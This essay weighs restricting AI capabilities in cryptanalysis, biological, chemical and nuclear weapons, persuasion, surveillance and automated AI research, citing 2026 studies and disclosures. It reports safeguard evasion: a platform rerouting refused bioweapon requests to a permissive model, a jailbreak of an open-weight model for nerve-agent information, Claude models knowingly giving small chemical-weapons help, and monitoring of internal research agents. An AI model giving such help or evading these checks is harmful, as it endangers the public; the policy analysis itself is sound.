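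On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the full AES-128 cipher has ten. Cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to learn how large the full cipher's safety margin is. Mythos Preview improved the best earlier attack on seven rounds by removing a step that required trying 256 possibilities. This change required extra calculations that offset some of the gain, and Anthropic puts the overall improvement at 200 to 800 times.

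The attack remains impossible to carry out. An attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. Even then, the attack would break only seven of the ten rounds.

The same day, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that roughly halved the effective length of its keys. The attack broke a small test version in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026). It was still impractical against the full-sized versions, and nobody had deployed HAWK. Its designers could have doubled the key length, but that would have made HAWK less efficient, and efficiency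 was its main attraction. They withdrew it from the American standards competition the next day.

Each attack cost about $100,000 in computing and needed little human direction. The researcher who supervised the work on HAWK was not a specialist in the mathematics involved. The model developed the AES attack in about a week, and two researchers spent nearly a month checking it. Matthew Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, finds it especially concerning that the HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model combined tools that experts already knew, so AI may find similar weaknesses elsewhere.

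Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, more than a month before publication. It also consulted academics and sent advance copies of its research to the US government and companies.

### The lattice papers

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results from unreleased Claude models. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and some problems about its points seem too hard even for a quantum computer to solve. Two American standards rely on such problems. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA provides digital signatures. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the internet company Cloudflare, usually alongside an older method.

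One of the papers describes a quantum method that solves some of these problems "asymptotically faster" than earlier ones, meaning that it is faster once the problem is large enough. Suppose one method takes n² steps to solve a problem of size n, and another takes 1,000n. The second is faster when n is a million but ten times slower when n is 100. Similarly, at the key sizes people use, Anthropic's method is far slower than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. It would need a quantum computer of a kind that nobody can build and more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, vastly more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

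Anthropic concluded that the results "lower our long-term confidence" in structured lattices, which have extra regularity that makes encryption more efficient. The other three papers increased its confidence in lattices without this structure. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, worries that later research could exploit the weakness, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

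### Two weeks of secrecy

Anthropic shared the results privately with several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. It also gave drafts to the US government. Some of the cryptographers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new independent panel of 21 researchers that includes Green. On the day of publication, the panel said in an initial assessment that the attack fell far short of breaking either standard, and it advised organisations to keep moving to the new methods. A computer had checked the logic of the proofs, but no independent human mathematicians had, and only AI models had compared the computer's version with the papers.

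Meanwhile, rumours spread that AI had broken RSA, an older encryption method that protects much of the internet. Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, said that because the result posed no immediate threat, "there was little reason to keep it secret for so long" (The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*). Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who saw a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure the public (The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'*, 2026).

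Two weeks is not long for experts to check new mathematics, and Anthropic had reason to want their opinion before publishing, but this does not explain why it left others to calm the public. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that Aaronson wrote three days before publication that a coming breakthrough would not endanger systems in use. Anthropic could have made the same short statement without revealing its method.

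OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's models on mathematical problems whose solutions might break encryption, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". OpenAI has not confirmed the instruction, which reportedly does not end all of its work on cryptography.

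Avoiding the problem lowers the risk that OpenAI will discover something dangerous and leak it, but somebody else may still make the discovery. Chris Peikert, a member of the review panel, wants AI companies to do almost the opposite: give academic cryptographers access to the strongest models and publish failed attacks as well as successful ones, so that people know which methods have withstood attack. His proposal would give defenders much more information but also increase the number of people who might find a serious break first.

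### The five tests applied

A flaw in widely used software can harm thousands of organisations at once, but most flaws do much less damage. Models such as Mythos Preview appear to help attackers a lot against undefended networks, but nobody has published a comparable measurement against live defenders. Skilled attackers gain less than beginners. Restrictions can keep the capability from others moderately well at first, but become less effective as other developers catch up.

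Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends on the stage of an attack. Maintainers need help finding flaws, and this help has great civilian value because programmers check code every day. Few people outside the security profession need a working exploit for somebody else's browser, and fewer still need a model that can take over a network. The tests therefore support temporarily restricting AI's ability to build advanced exploits and carry out whole attacks, with early access for maintainers and people responding to attacks. They weigh against withholding ordinary help with finding and fixing bugs.

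Code-breaking could do much more harm. A practical attack on a widely used cipher could expose banking, medical records and government secrets at once, and replacing the cipher would take years. But nobody can carry out the published attacks on AES and lattice-based cryptography, so they don't help criminals. Restricting such results would prevent no attacks for now, and it would keep cryptographers from learning which methods to trust.

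If an attack were practical, the main problem would be keeping others from getting the method. A mathematical method can fit in a short paper, and other researchers may work it out independently, as Morland did with the hydrogen bomb. A developer that found such an attack should probably withhold the method and tell the people who can replace the cipher. It would eventually have to tell everyone else which cipher to stop using. That warning would show attackers where to look, and if the weakness resembled the one in HAWK, they might already have the mathematical tools to find it.

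## Should AI that could help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons be restricted?

A hacker can carry out a whole attack from a laptop, but anyone who wants a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon has to make or obtain something physical. A language model can do only part of that work. The harm a restriction would prevent depends on how many would-be attackers could succeed only with a model's help.

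### Knowledge, skill, materials and equipment

Anyone making a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon has to know the steps, have the skill to carry them out, and obtain the materials and a suitable laboratory. They must then produce enough of the weapon and deliver it without getting caught. A language model mostly supplies knowledge. It can summarise scientific papers, plan a project and suggest why an experiment failed, but it cannot supply a virus, a controlled chemical or a laboratory.

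Hands-on skill is a less clear case. Biologists learn much of it, such as how to tell by eye whether cells are healthy, by watching and practising. A model can explain what to look for and comment on a photograph, but the user still has to do the work. Machines may eventually do more of it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes systems in which language models plan and carry out physical experiments. An attacker would still need access to an automated laboratory, whose owner could check customers' identities.

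The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, money and its own laboratories. It killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, but its attempts at biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone. Scientists at SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, nevertheless warn against relying on attackers' inexperience. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

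Governments can also restrict materials. The United States recently imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. An international treaty controls many ingredients of chemical weapons. These rules apply whether or not the buyer has used AI.

### A trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI helps beginners with real laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.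 The virus in the trial was a harmless one used in gene therapy. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the group without AI.

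Because so few people finished, the researchers later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about a quarter, or it might have more than doubled it.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, since 73 of the 77 people who had them failed. It is much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, but the actual rates were so low that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

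Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model an image of their work. More experienced users might have got more help from the same models. The trial also did not include obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, so it could not measure whether AI would help with those steps or how often people would fail at them. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

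The models have also improved. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. The models frequently gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments for a task, whereas a 2026 model recommended the right ones. If bad advice held participants back as much as poor manual skill did, newer models could help novices considerably more. But people still need the skill to follow correct advice, and as of October 2026 nobody had published a comparable laboratory trial with that year's models.

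### Larger gains on a computer

AI helps novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with hands-on laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. On several tests, the models alone scored higher than novices using them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models despite safeguards.

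Studies in which people write plans for obtaining a weapon have had mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several, including two 2024 trials that detected no significant benefit from AI and a 2025 trial in which Anthropic measured a 2.53-fold uplift from Claude Opus 4. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, PhD-level biologists with AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

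Before releasing its model Beam, the company Reflection ran a trial to test whether Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, already did. If it did not, releasing Beam would add little to the risk. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but acknowledges that the sample was small and one result was an outlier. Both limitations are reasons to doubt the conclusion, and a small trial can easily miss a real effect.

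None of these studies measured how much AI helps trained scientists in a laboratory. Microbiologists already have the hands-on skill that the novices lacked and can recognise a wrong answer, so the same advice might help them more, although they also have less to learn from it. The most important gain may be for competent scientists in neighbouring fields, who could use a model to fill in the expertise they lack.

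### The developers' danger levels

Anthropic has two thresholds for AI models that could help make chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known weapon of this kind. It reaches the second if it could significantly help better-resourced groups make new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

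Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the first threshold. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company was confident that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but can no longer give that assurance about later models. Anthropic's June 2026 system card says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though the company judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

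OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has similar levels. A model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI has treated its leading models as High since July 2025, also as a precaution.

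Both companies therefore restrict models because of risks they cannot rule out, and both judge their own products. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests also don't always do so. In some tests where Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 operated a computer, the models knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026).

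### Five cases from Anthropic's own service

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could help develop biological weapons. It believed no private company had published such evidence before.

In one case, a user sought help with a grant application for a project at a military research institute that would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's classifier blocked the request. Investigators traced it to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude. The platform's developer then configured it to use a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days.

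Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because of the safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models, the researcher switched to two older, weaker ones. Anthropic estimates that these gave only limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design.

In the other three cases, the classifiers hardly interfered, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons. A customer of another reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The project aimed to weaken a virus by removing a gene, but the same knowledge could help somebody preserve or strengthen that gene's effect. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely with medical goals such as new painkillers.

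Anthropic does not accuse any of these scientists of intending harm and does not regard the cases as evidence of an imminent attack. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot judge how suspicious the work was. In 30 days of use by institutions linked to adversary states, it counted about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intentions in such technical work, and that advanced biological capabilities can be offered safely only through programmes for trusted users. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, agrees. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), he argues for denying models with these capabilities to researchers in Russia, China and North Korea, which he says continue to develop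 prohibited weapons. The chikungunya case suggests that denying access would be hard if another company's model accepts the requests that Claude refuses.

### Models that design biology

Some AI models learn from DNA, proteins or chemical structures rather than mainly from ordinary text. Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used two of them, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs produced viruses that killed *E. coli*, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the New York Times that chatbots currently had a relatively limited effect on biological risk, but that this could change as specialised biological models develop.

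Design models can also work on chemicals. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) describes an experiment in which a drug-discovery model, redirected to look for toxic molecules, proposed 40,000 in six hours. A proposed molecule is far from a weapon, because someone still has to make it and test whether it behaves as predicted.

Until recently, a user needed some expertise to operate such tools. An AI agent can now run them for a beginner, or generate and test many more designs for an expert. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an agent and a tool together may have abilities that do not appear when a developer tests each model separately.

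#### Leaving out the dangerous data

Evo 2's developers published its weights, so they could not rely on a classifier or on vetting users. Instead, they trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants. The model performed poorly on those viruses, which also made it less useful for designing vaccines against them.

Someone with the model's weights can add such data back. In a 2025 experiment, James Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and it regained only some of the missing ability. On a test of predicting which mutations help a virus escape immunity, the retrained model scored 0.6, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents could make this kind of retraining easier for people who lack the skill to do it themselves.

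Data removal seems to hold up better in language models. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removed text related to biological threats from the training data of several small models. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text. But they could still use the missing information if a user supplied it or a search tool found it, so the method works best for knowledge that is hard to find.

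#### Managed access to tools and data

A developer can host a design model and let only vetted scientists use its riskier functions. Google DeepMind plans to give trusted access to its specialised science models through Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab has £100 million in government funding and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Managed access can also apply to data. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, and colleagues have proposed keeping most biological data open while vetting people who want the small part that links genetic changes to dangerous traits in viruses. This could matter because a biological model may need far less computing power than a frontier language model, so controls on chips would do little to prevent someone from training one. Nobody can withdraw data that are already public, so the proposal would mainly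 protect new results.

### Nuclear weapons

A language model adds less to the danger from nuclear weapons, because design information is already secret by law and the main obstacle to building a weapon is still getting fissile material.

Developers should block requests for weapons designs, since few people have a legitimate reason to ask for them. They need government help to do this because a private company does not know exactly which details are secret. For this reason, Anthropic developed a classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Anthropic reported that in early tests the classifier was 96% accurate at separating worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones.

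### The five tests and the cost to research

| Capability | Severity | Uplift | Excludability | Loss to defenders and other lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step help with known biological weapons | Possibly a pandemic | Large on a computer; modest and uncertain in the laboratory | Moderate, since some open-weight models also help | Small if the filter is narrow |
| Advanced research on dangerous viruses and toxins | Possibly worse than any natural pandemic | Probably greatest for trained people, but unmeasured in the laboratory | Low against state laboratories | Large for vaccine and drug research |
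| Help with chemical weapons | Many deaths, mostly near the release | Little public evidence | Moderate, with controls on ingredients | Small for weapons; large for toxicology in general |
| Nuclear weapon design | Destruction of a city | Small without fissile material | High, because of the material | Very small |

Biological weapons could do so much harm that even a small change in the probability of an attack matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future version of the Hong trial showed a fivefold uplift. The 2025 trial's estimate of uplift was far below fivefold, and the same forecasters had overestimated how many novices would succeed.

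Open-weight models limit what a restriction can achieve. CBS News reported that the security firm Mindgard got Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi 2.6 to produce information on biological weapons and nerve agents. Such answers may be wrong, as participants in the Hong trial discovered, but they will probably improve as the models do.

Defenders also need the capability. A vaccine team may have to study how a virus escapes immunity, which an attacker would also want to know. Delaying that research could be harmful because a vaccine takes months to test and manufacture, whereas a software maintainer can sometimes release a patch within days. Classifiers as broad as Fable 5's also affect many biologists and chemists who do not work on viruses.

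Supporters of restriction reply that vetting can give access to the scientists who need the capability. Vetting should work well for a large vaccine company or a famous university, but a new laboratory in a poor country may find it harder to prove its credentials, even if it is the first to see an outbreak. Narrower filters would help, and researchers are developing ways to test them. *BioTIER* (2026), for example, is a benchmark for refusals that target biological risks rather than biology in general.

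Others would rely more on controls outside the model. Many scientists think existing measures are sufficient, according to MIT Technology Review. Screening DNA orders can stop a lone attacker whatever model they use, but a state can make its own DNA. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) explains that RAND analysts therefore think cutting off information and materials may block an individual, but that governments mostly have to deter other states.

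The tests strongly support refusing the public detailed help with known biological and chemical weapons, since lawful users lose little and the refusal may stop some individuals. They also support vetted access to the most dangerous parts of virus and toxin research, provided that qualified scientists can get approval quickly. They do not support withholding ordinary biology, because the loss to medicine would be large and nobody has shown that the restriction would prevent attacks.

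## What about persuasion, surveillance and automated AI research?

Persuasion, surveillance and automated AI research are harder to restrict than weapons work because they involve tasks that people ask AI models to do every day, such as arguing a case, matching two lists of names or debugging an experiment. People also disagree about whom a restriction should keep out.

### Persuading strangers by text

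*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) is the strongest test so far of AI against skilled human persuaders. In its four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

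The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Experience | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None required | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
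| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | Among the best of 1,154 entrants in an online persuasion contest | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | An average of nearly nine years of competition | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

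The AI models shifted opinions by 13 or 14 points, and no individual human matched their average.

Speed seems to explain most of the difference. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

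In the fourth experiment, each participant could give some of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and a real campaign would first have to get a voter to spend 14 minutes in a chat. Repeated conversations might have a longer-lasting effect, but the study did not test this.

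#### Could anyone reserve persuasion?

The researchers used six commercial models from four companies. For the political conversations, they told the models to persuade by providing information, as a good tutor or a health service's chatbot does. A developer can make a model refuse to write propaganda for an obvious influence operation, but it cannot remove the ability to present relevant facts without making the model much less useful to nearly everyone.

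The experiment with the slower AI suggests another approach, which is to limit a model's speed. A model limited to 50 words every 90 seconds loses its advantage over good debaters, but it would also be useless for most office work. A propagandist could still run thousands of slow conversations at once, and the limit would not apply to anyone running an open-weight model.

Reserving persuasive AI for approved users could also do harm. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could influence public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A list of approved campaigns would give that power to whoever wrote the list. Small charities and local activists could gain most from a cheap, skilled advocate, but they might not get on the list.

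Controls on how widely messages spread look more promising. A social network can limit automated accounts and check that its users are real people, whichever model wrote the messages. Labeling messages as AI-generated is a weaker remedy, because research has not found that it makes them less persuasive.

### Profiles of a whole population

Companies collect much of the data needed for mass surveillance before any government asks for it. Phone apps record where people go, shops record what they buy, and data brokers gather these records and sell them in bulk. In 2018, the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company, but American agencies have bought similar location data from brokers without a warrant.

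To turn these records into profiles, software first works out which ones belong to the same person. A phone that is at one address every night and at a school every weekday probably belongs to a teacher who lives at that address, even if the data include no name. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that knowing where a person had been at four different times was enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of 1.5 million phone users. A language model can then read each person's posts, messages or police reports and summarise their opinions and friendships. Finally, an official can search the results in ordinary English, for example by asking for every civil servant who attended a particular demonstration.

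Earlier police states needed enormous numbers of people for this work. In 1989, the East German secret police had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants, for a population of around 16 million. If an analyst needed two days to write one profile, profiling ten million people would take about 87,000 analysts a full year. If a model could write each profile for a dollar, the same work would cost $10 million. These profiling figures are invented, but they show how AI could remove a practical limit on surveillance without any change in the law.

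No test of AI surveillance is as careful as the persuasion study, because governments rarely let outsiders measure their systems. The clearest cases come from leaks and interviews, such as the accounts of Lavender, a system that scored most of Gaza's population. These cases suggest that a state can profile people on this scale, but they provide little evidence of how accurate the profiles are.

Surveillance needs to be more accurate for some purposes than for others. If 1,000 people in a country of ten million were planning violence, a system that classified 99% of people correctly would find 990 of them but also flag about 100,000 innocent people, so it would be a poor way to find terrorists. It would be much better at listing the people who went to a demonstration, since location data record that directly, and a government that wants to frighten its critics may not mind some mistakes.

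#### When the government is the user to restrain

Weapons controls usually leave the most dangerous equipment with the state. Similar controls on AI surveillance would leave it with governments, which many people fear most because they can arrest people as well as watch them. The controls could keep a stalker or blackmailer from using a model to find somebody's home, but they would not protect a dissident whose own government still had the tool.

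Developers can try to restrain the state through their terms of use, and domestic surveillance was one of the issues in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. But an agency that dislikes one developer's terms can look for another supplier or run an open-weight model on its own computers.

Laws on data and its use reach further. In April 2024, the US House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The European Union's AI Act bans indiscriminately scraping images to build facial recognition databases, though it exempts systems used only for national security. A legislature that wants to prevent mass profiling has to restrict its own police and intelligence services and give a court or an inspector enough access to check that they comply.

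Withholding the models themselves would disrupt much more useful work than banning particular uses. Banks match records to find fraud, journalists search leaked files for evidence of corruption, and health officials trace outbreaks, all with much the same software used for surveillance. A ban on compiling profiles of people nobody suspects of wrongdoing would not affect most of this work.

### AI that speeds up AI research

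An AI system that is good at AI research could help its owner improve every other capability, including hacking and biology, so some people consider AI research the most strategic capability. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, a system would design and build its own successor without human help. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have achieved this.

#### What the companies measure

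In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were getting 3.1 working days of effort from AI agents for every day of human work. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

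Anthropic grades its research work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the work was at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that none was at AL5. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for this grading and that relying on AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

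These figures measure how much work AI does, not how fast research advances. An agent may write ten times as much code while everyone still waits for the same computers to test it.

#### Has the pace doubled?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that in September Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

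METR's estimate is close to a doubling, but it is too early to call the doubling sustained. The estimate rests on about a year of benchmark scores, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the scores are analysed. It falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Many of the tests also have clear answers, which real research often lacks.

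The cause is uncertain too. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, because Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. He uses a formula in which

progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for research. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast. Doubling both makes it twice as fast.

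The formula also gives a reason to doubt employees' estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If the whole company's research labour had grown twelvefold, the formula would predict nearly four times the earlier pace even with no extra computing power. Part of the gap may be because the newest model had been in use for only a short time, but people may also overestimate how much it helps them.

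#### The case for a few secured laboratories

METR found that unreleased internal models accounted for much of the speed-up, so the strongest research systems are already restricted in practice. Supporters of this restriction can argue that publishing the weights of a model that excels at AI research would help others rebuild capabilities that developers had withheld. A filter on requests about viruses would offer little protection if someone could use an unrestricted research agent to build a biological model without the filter.

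A laboratory can also monitor its agents. Anthropic has about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, and a monitor checks every action before it happens. In August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Nobody could make everyone who downloaded an agent monitor it this way. Anthropic admits in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that defences against the risks of automated research are less developed than defences against cyberattacks.

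Automated AI research is easier to contain than persuasion because it depends more on computing power. By Tadepalli's formula, a group with the same research labour but 1% of the computing power would advance about an eighth as fast. In practice it would be slower still, because AI labour also runs on chips. Tadepalli concludes that regulators who want to slow automated research should restrict computing power for research. A rule that covered only particular models might achieve less. When OpenAI tightened security for Astra in August, the computing power it used for experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, but work on other models offset about 85% of the decline.

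#### The case against hiding them

Outsiders cannot judge a danger when companies keep the evidence private. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably have concluded that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from a jump with Mythos. The acceleration became clear only when METR added the unreleased models. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

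In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but said that publishing the details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may be right that the details would help others go faster, but Anthropic still decided which evidence about its own risks the public could see.

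This matters because the same data are relevant to whether a company should slow down. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Secrecy also concentrates power. Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, The Decoder reported. If only two or three companies had such systems, they could pull ahead of everyone else in any field they chose, and they would have far fewer employees who could object. University researchers who study how to keep AI under control would have to work with weaker tools.

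Independent inspection answers part of this objection without releasing the models. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its own risk teams', and OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. An inspector can report that research has doubled in speed without explaining how. But inspection doesn't spread the benefits, and a company can withdraw access that the law doesn't require it to give.

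### Where the tests fail

| Test | Persuasion | Mass surveillance | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Undecided; single conversations have small lasting effects | Very high under a repressive government | Undecided; possibly the highest of all |
| Uplift | Large against human persuaders; unmeasured in real campaigns | Probably large for a state that already has the data | Undecided; estimates of AI's contribution differ widely |
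| Excludability | Fails | Fails against the state | Passes while few companies have the weights and the chips |
| Attack and defence | Undecided; rivals can use the same models | Favours restriction, since people gain little protection by profiling others | Undecided; it could speed up safety research too |
| Civilian value lost | Fails | Fails for a ban on models; passes for a ban on mass profiling | Undecided; research agents are also coding agents |

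The case for restricting access to AI persuasion is the weakest, and better evidence of harm would not make it convincing, because anyone can already buy models with this skill. The harm from surveillance is easier to establish, but a restriction on customers would not cover the most dangerous user.

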